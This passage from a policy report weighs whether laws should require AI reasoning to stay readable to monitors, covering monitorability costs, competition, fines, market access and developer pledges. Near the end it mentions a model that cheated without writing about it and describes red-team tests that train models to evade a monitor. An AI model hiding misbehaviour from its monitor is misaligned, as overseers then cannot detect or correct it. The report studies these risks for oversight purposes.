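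## Penalties, costs and competition

A developer that expects inspectors to catch a violation may still commit it if complying would cost more than the penalty. The right penalty therefore depends on the monitorability tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance a developer accepts to keep a model monitorable. The tax also affects competition, because a developer that accepts it may lose customers to one that doesn't.

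### Measuring the monitorability tax

OpenAI measured one form of the tax in December 2025. Its researchers trained models of different sizes, using about 100 times as much computing in the first stage of training for the largest as for the smallest. They then gave every model the same further training in mathematics, science and coding, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared how easy models of equal ability were to monitor.

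A larger model does more computing for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Researchers found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing in total.

Suppose a large model costs 10 cents per thousand tokens and solves a task in 2,000 tokens, so the task costs 20 cents. A smaller model costs 3 cents per thousand but needs 10,000 tokens, so the same task costs 30 cents. The tax is 10 cents a task, or 50%, and the monitor has five times as much text to read. At a million tasks a day, the developer would pay an extra $36.5 million a year.

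The developer could instead spend the extra 10 cents to let the large model reason for longer. OpenAI found that the smaller model would then be slightly less capable than the large one but considerably easier to monitor. So the tax can be either extra computing or lost capability.

These results have several limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. The tests resembled the training tasks, and the comparison did not account for how long users have to wait. The method also helps little with the hardest tasks, where no smaller model can match a larger one by reasoning for longer.

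The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a different form of the tax in 2025. Its R1 model tended to mix languages in its chain of thought, so DeepSeek rewarded it for using just one. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Monitoring adds an expense as well, and OpenAI says that checking every run in which customers' copies of GPT-6 Astra use tools has a "significant compute cost".

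Giving up latent reasoning, which isn't in human language, could be the largest cost of keeping AI reasoning readable, but nobody has measured it. Delaney, Guest and Araujo (2025), in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that models that reason this way might perform as well for less money. When the report came out, Delaney added that nobody could know how much less until such models overtook the best conventional ones. Delaney had informally asked some technical AI safety researchers to guess. Their median guess was that latent reasoning would make models ten times as efficient by the time AI reaches general human ability, but the guesses varied enormously.

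Forecasts of this kind can be wrong even when a regulator makes them, as the Consolidated Audit Trail's budget showed. The tax may also fall. Bakker and Anwar report that their extra training stage helped monitors predict unsafe answers even from models with undamaged reasoning. A developer would pay for that stage once per model, whereas longer reasoning adds to the cost of every task.

### When a developer would drop readable reasoning

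Delaney and colleagues describe a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models monitorable, but each fears losing to a competitor that doesn't. The remedy could be a voluntary agreement between companies, domestic law or an international agreement. They argue that which one is needed depends on how much developers give up by keeping their models monitorable, compared with the benefit to society.

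An example with two developers, A and B, shows why. Each earns $10 billion a year while both keep their models' reasoning readable. If only one drops it, that company's models become cheaper to run and it takes customers from the other. If both drop it, competition passes the savings on to customers, and both companies have more accidents that they can't explain. The table gives invented annual profits in billions of dollars, with A's first:

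| | B keeps it | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps it | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| A drops it | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

A earns more by dropping readable reasoning whatever B does. It gets 13 instead of 10 if B keeps it, and 8 instead of 6 if B drops it. B is in the same position, so both drop it and earn 8, although each would earn 10 if both kept it.

Now suppose the tax is smaller, so that a developer that drops readable reasoning alone earns 11 before any bad publicity, which reduces its earnings by 1.5. A would then earn 9.5 by dropping it alone, less than the 10 it earns when both companies keep it. But if A believes B has already dropped it, A expects to earn 6.5 by following and only 6 by not following. The main danger is now a mistaken belief about a competitor, so a voluntary agreement can work if each company can check on the other. Jakub Pachocki was worried about such a mistake in September,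 when he tried to stop "confused reporting" about Astra from starting a race. Davies and Bearman argue that if all developers disclosed the same indicators, each would have some assurance that the others were also bearing the tax.

With the larger tax in the table, bad publicity isn't enough to keep companies from dropping readable reasoning, and legal penalties have to make up the difference. If the expected penalty is more than $3 billion a year, each company does better by keeping readable reasoning, whatever its competitor does. A somewhat smaller penalty would stop only one of the two companies from dropping it. At $2.5 billion, A would earn $10.5 billion by being the only one to drop it, but B would then earn $5.5 billion by following and $6 billion by keeping it. Delaney also mentions a milder domestic measure, which is for governments to buy only models that reach a certain level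 of monitorability.

Verification can sometimes work without a penalty, even with the larger tax. Suppose A and B expect to compete for three years, and each will drop readable reasoning as soon as it learns that the other has. A earns 30 by keeping it. If A drops it and B finds out after one year, A earns 13 + 8 + 8 = 29. If B takes two years to find out, A earns 13 + 13 + 8 = 34. The threat that B will follow therefore deters A only if B would discover the change within about 14 months.

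This threat fails if A expects the competition to end within a year, because A then compares only 13 with 10. Some developers may expect this. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

A domestic penalty also fails if B is abroad and outside the law's reach. B drops readable reasoning and earns 13, while A obeys the law and earns 6. A's government then has a reason to weaken the law or seek an agreement with B's. Delaney thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be difficult but possible, if both came to see monitoring as in their own interest.

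### How large a fine would have to be

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the developer has to pay it. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine providers for negligent as well as intentional breaches, and for refusing to let it evaluate a model. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

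Suppose a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could gain €1 billion by secretly breaking a rule on readable reasoning, and inspectors have a 20% chance of finding out:

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €1.5 billion | €300 million | 67% |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | $600,000 | Even certainty is too little |
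| California | $1 million | $200,000 | Even certainty is too little |

California's fine would deter this developer only if a court counted roughly 5,000 separate violations. The EU's maximum fine is much higher, but at a 20% chance of detection it would deter only violations that gain the developer less than 0.6% of its turnover.

To deter this developer at the same chance of detection, the maximum fine would have to exceed €5 billion, or 10% of turnover. The EU already allows fines of up to 10% under its Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest online platforms. Better inspection would also work if it raised the chance of detection to 70%, because the expected fine under the present ceiling would then be €1.05 billion, slightly more than the gain. Spending more on inspection can therefore replace a large increase in fines, and it is less likely to ruin a company that made an honest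 mistake.

None of these laws makes unreadable reasoning an offence. A developer currently risks a fine only for related failures, such as hiding a loss of monitorability that it was required to report.

### Keeping a model off the market

The AI Act also lets the Commission order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer in the example earns a quarter of its turnover in the EU, it takes in about €240 million a week there. The largest possible fine would equal about six weeks of those sales, so a long exclusion would cost far more.

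Withdrawing a model that is already in use also hurts the hospitals, banks and software companies that build products on it. A regulator will hesitate to do that, and the developer knows it. Refusing to approve the next model hurts fewer people, and US regulators got an admission from Volkswagen that way. The developer has to supply the evidence and loses sales until it does. A delay of a few weeks can take away much of a leading model's value when competitors may overtake it within months.

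But the AI Act does not require approval before release, so the Commission has the cruder of the two powers. The proposed MONITOR Act in the United States would create a licence that a regulator could refuse.

Market access also gives a regulator some influence over foreign developers, because they need permission to sell to its citizens. The regulator has less influence over a model that a company uses only internally, since the company isn't asking to sell it. A law could extend that influence somewhat by making approval of a company's next product depend on whether its internal models comply. The law could do little about a developer that releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download, because no authority can recall all the copies.

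A fine is enough for a missing log or a late report. But if a developer can't show that its model is monitorable, the regulator should refuse approval, because a fine would let the developer pay to keep running a model that nobody can oversee.

### What developers have promised

The GPT-6 Astra system card contains the most direct promise from a developer. OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, meaning that they behave as intended in new situations. It also warned that if monitoring declined as much in future models as it did in Astra, it would probably soon lose much of its confidence that it could detect misaligned behaviour.

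This promise is better than none, but nobody outside OpenAI could enforce it. OpenAI hasn't specified which test defines the limit, what score would cross it or what the company would do then. It would also decide for itself whether new evidence of alignment was good enough. Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, hoped that the leading companies would go further and jointly commit never to train their most capable models with unmonitorable designs. Micah Carroll, another OpenAI researcher, argued that shared limits were in everyone's interest.

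Industry norms require less of developers. The Frontier Model Forum prefers designs that need a written chain of thought, but only until other methods give similar insight into a model. Its brief gives the easy example of a developer rejecting a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. The brief gives no similar advice about a change that would make a model much cheaper.

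California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and penalises them for not following it. A company that voluntarily included a numerical limit on lost monitorability in its framework would therefore break the law if it ignored that limit. It could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI on 29 September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan that relies on independent audits and internal controls and keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation.

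The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those added in December. By the end of that month, each company is to hire an external auditor, form a team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

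None of these dated commitments mentions readable reasoning. Each company writes its own minimum standards, so it could include readable reasoning or leave it out. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. Each company also hires its own auditor, an arrangement that did not protect Wirecard's investors.

In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a more ambitious plan, a standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed modelling it on FINRA, which has power because the law requires most brokers to join and the SEC supervises it. A body that developers could leave whenever its rules became expensive would be much weaker.

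Auditors also need a clear claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that people are talking about verification before the science can support it, since companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. This objection applies to a promise to stay "monitorable", but less to a promise to keep opaque serial depth below a certain multiple of a public model's, or to declare every reward that depended on the reasoning text.

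Companies sometimes accept delays for safety. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training after the year's incidents. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the heads of the two companies, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, agree that AI development needs to slow down. But *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories include Pachocki, says that competition puts intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort. As of early December 2026, the leading developers do not appear to have agreed on any joint limit on the loss of monitorability.

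### The case against a mandate

Some people who value readable reasoning doubt that the law should require it. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) said that most policy interventions in this area have complex trade-offs. Korbak thought at least two measures seemed to have no significant drawback: developing tests of monitorability, and using the results in decisions about training and release.

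Critics can argue that a mandate is useful only if the tax, meaning the efficiency developers give up to keep reasoning readable, is moderate. If the tax is small, developers will mostly accept it anyway and a law adds only paperwork. If it is large, a law will drive development abroad or collapse under pressure. Delaney guessed that readable reasoning would probably lose out if the alternative were more than about three times as efficient, and the researchers Delaney asked expected ten times.

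That range may still matter. Emission controls cost car makers a moderate amount, and many firms that could easily have afforded them still cheated. Astra suggests that AI is already in this range, since OpenAI thought monitorability valuable and still released a less monitorable model. Supporters of a domestic law should say openly that it probably won't last long if the tax does turn out to be tenfold.

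Critics also warn that a mandate would write a temporary method into law. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in September that the chain of thought was always too fragile to be a long-term basis for safety, and that it would be a mistake to make its legibility a principle. There is a precedent in financial regulation, where the SEC took 25 years to accept audit trails in place of unalterable storage.

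Aviation rules avoided this problem by specifying what a recorder must capture and leaving the technique open. A requirement that misbehaviour be detectable, whatever the method, is equally flexible. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation also replied to Achiam that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it is useful and has no replacement. Even a few more years of insight into how models reason could help researchers develop that replacement.

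A mandate might also reward reasoning that only looks readable. OpenAI's 2025 experiment is strong evidence for this, because it produced a model that cheated without writing about it. Requiring developers to declare their training rewards would help, as would harder tests. Redwood Research suggests telling a model to do a secret harmful task while avoiding the monitor, then improving the instructions, and finally training the model to evade detection. If the chain of thought is only decorative, the model should fail these tests, since it can do the harmful task without it. But developers will learn to prepare for any test that decides whether they can sell a model, so the regulator would have to keep changing the tests.

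The burden on firms that comply is the hardest objection to answer. In the two-developer example, a law that applied only to A left A with less than half of B's profit. A regulator can reduce this gap by requiring foreign companies to comply before they sell in its territory, and flight recorders show that countries can agree on common standards, though slowly. Open-weight models are easier to inspect in one respect, because anyone can calculate their depth, but they can also be retrained by anyone to reason less readably. A mandate for the leading developers would still cover the most capable models first, which is a benefit even if developers not bound by it later catch up.

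In lending, the duty to give reasons encouraged firms to build explanation software. This suggests that a law requiring written reasoning from AI might encourage better tools, such as methods that read a model's internal activity directly, rather than discourage them. But some of the explanation software produced reasons little better than random ones, so a regulator shouldn't accept a new tool just because it exists.

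The third paragraph of the draft duty assesses a model only by what a monitor can detect from its reasoning and actions. It should also allow any substitute method that detects misbehaviour at least as reliably in the same tests. OpenAI says its monitorability evaluations could be used to compare methods based on a model's internal activity.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests another substitute, in which a separate AI system translates a model's unreadable reasoning into readable text. The translation could be fluent but wrong, so it would have to pass the same tests. The regulator could also use Davies and Bearman's uplift indicator to decide when to relax the duty. If monitors do equally well without the chain of thought because other methods have improved, there is less reason to make developers preserve it.

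Delaney also raised a doubt about what happens when a mandate ends. If developers avoided latent reasoning for a few years and the restriction then collapsed, they might all apply their accumulated computing power to the newly permitted designs at once, and AI capabilities could jump dangerously fast. Delaney was unsure how much weight to give this possibility, but still thought readable reasoning was worth trying to preserve.

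An automatic expiry date would make such a jump more likely, because every developer could prepare for the same day. A review date is safer if the duty continues until the regulator changes it. The regulator could then loosen the limit in small steps, for example by raising the permitted opaque serial depth from 1.5 to 2 times the reference model's and studying the results before going further.
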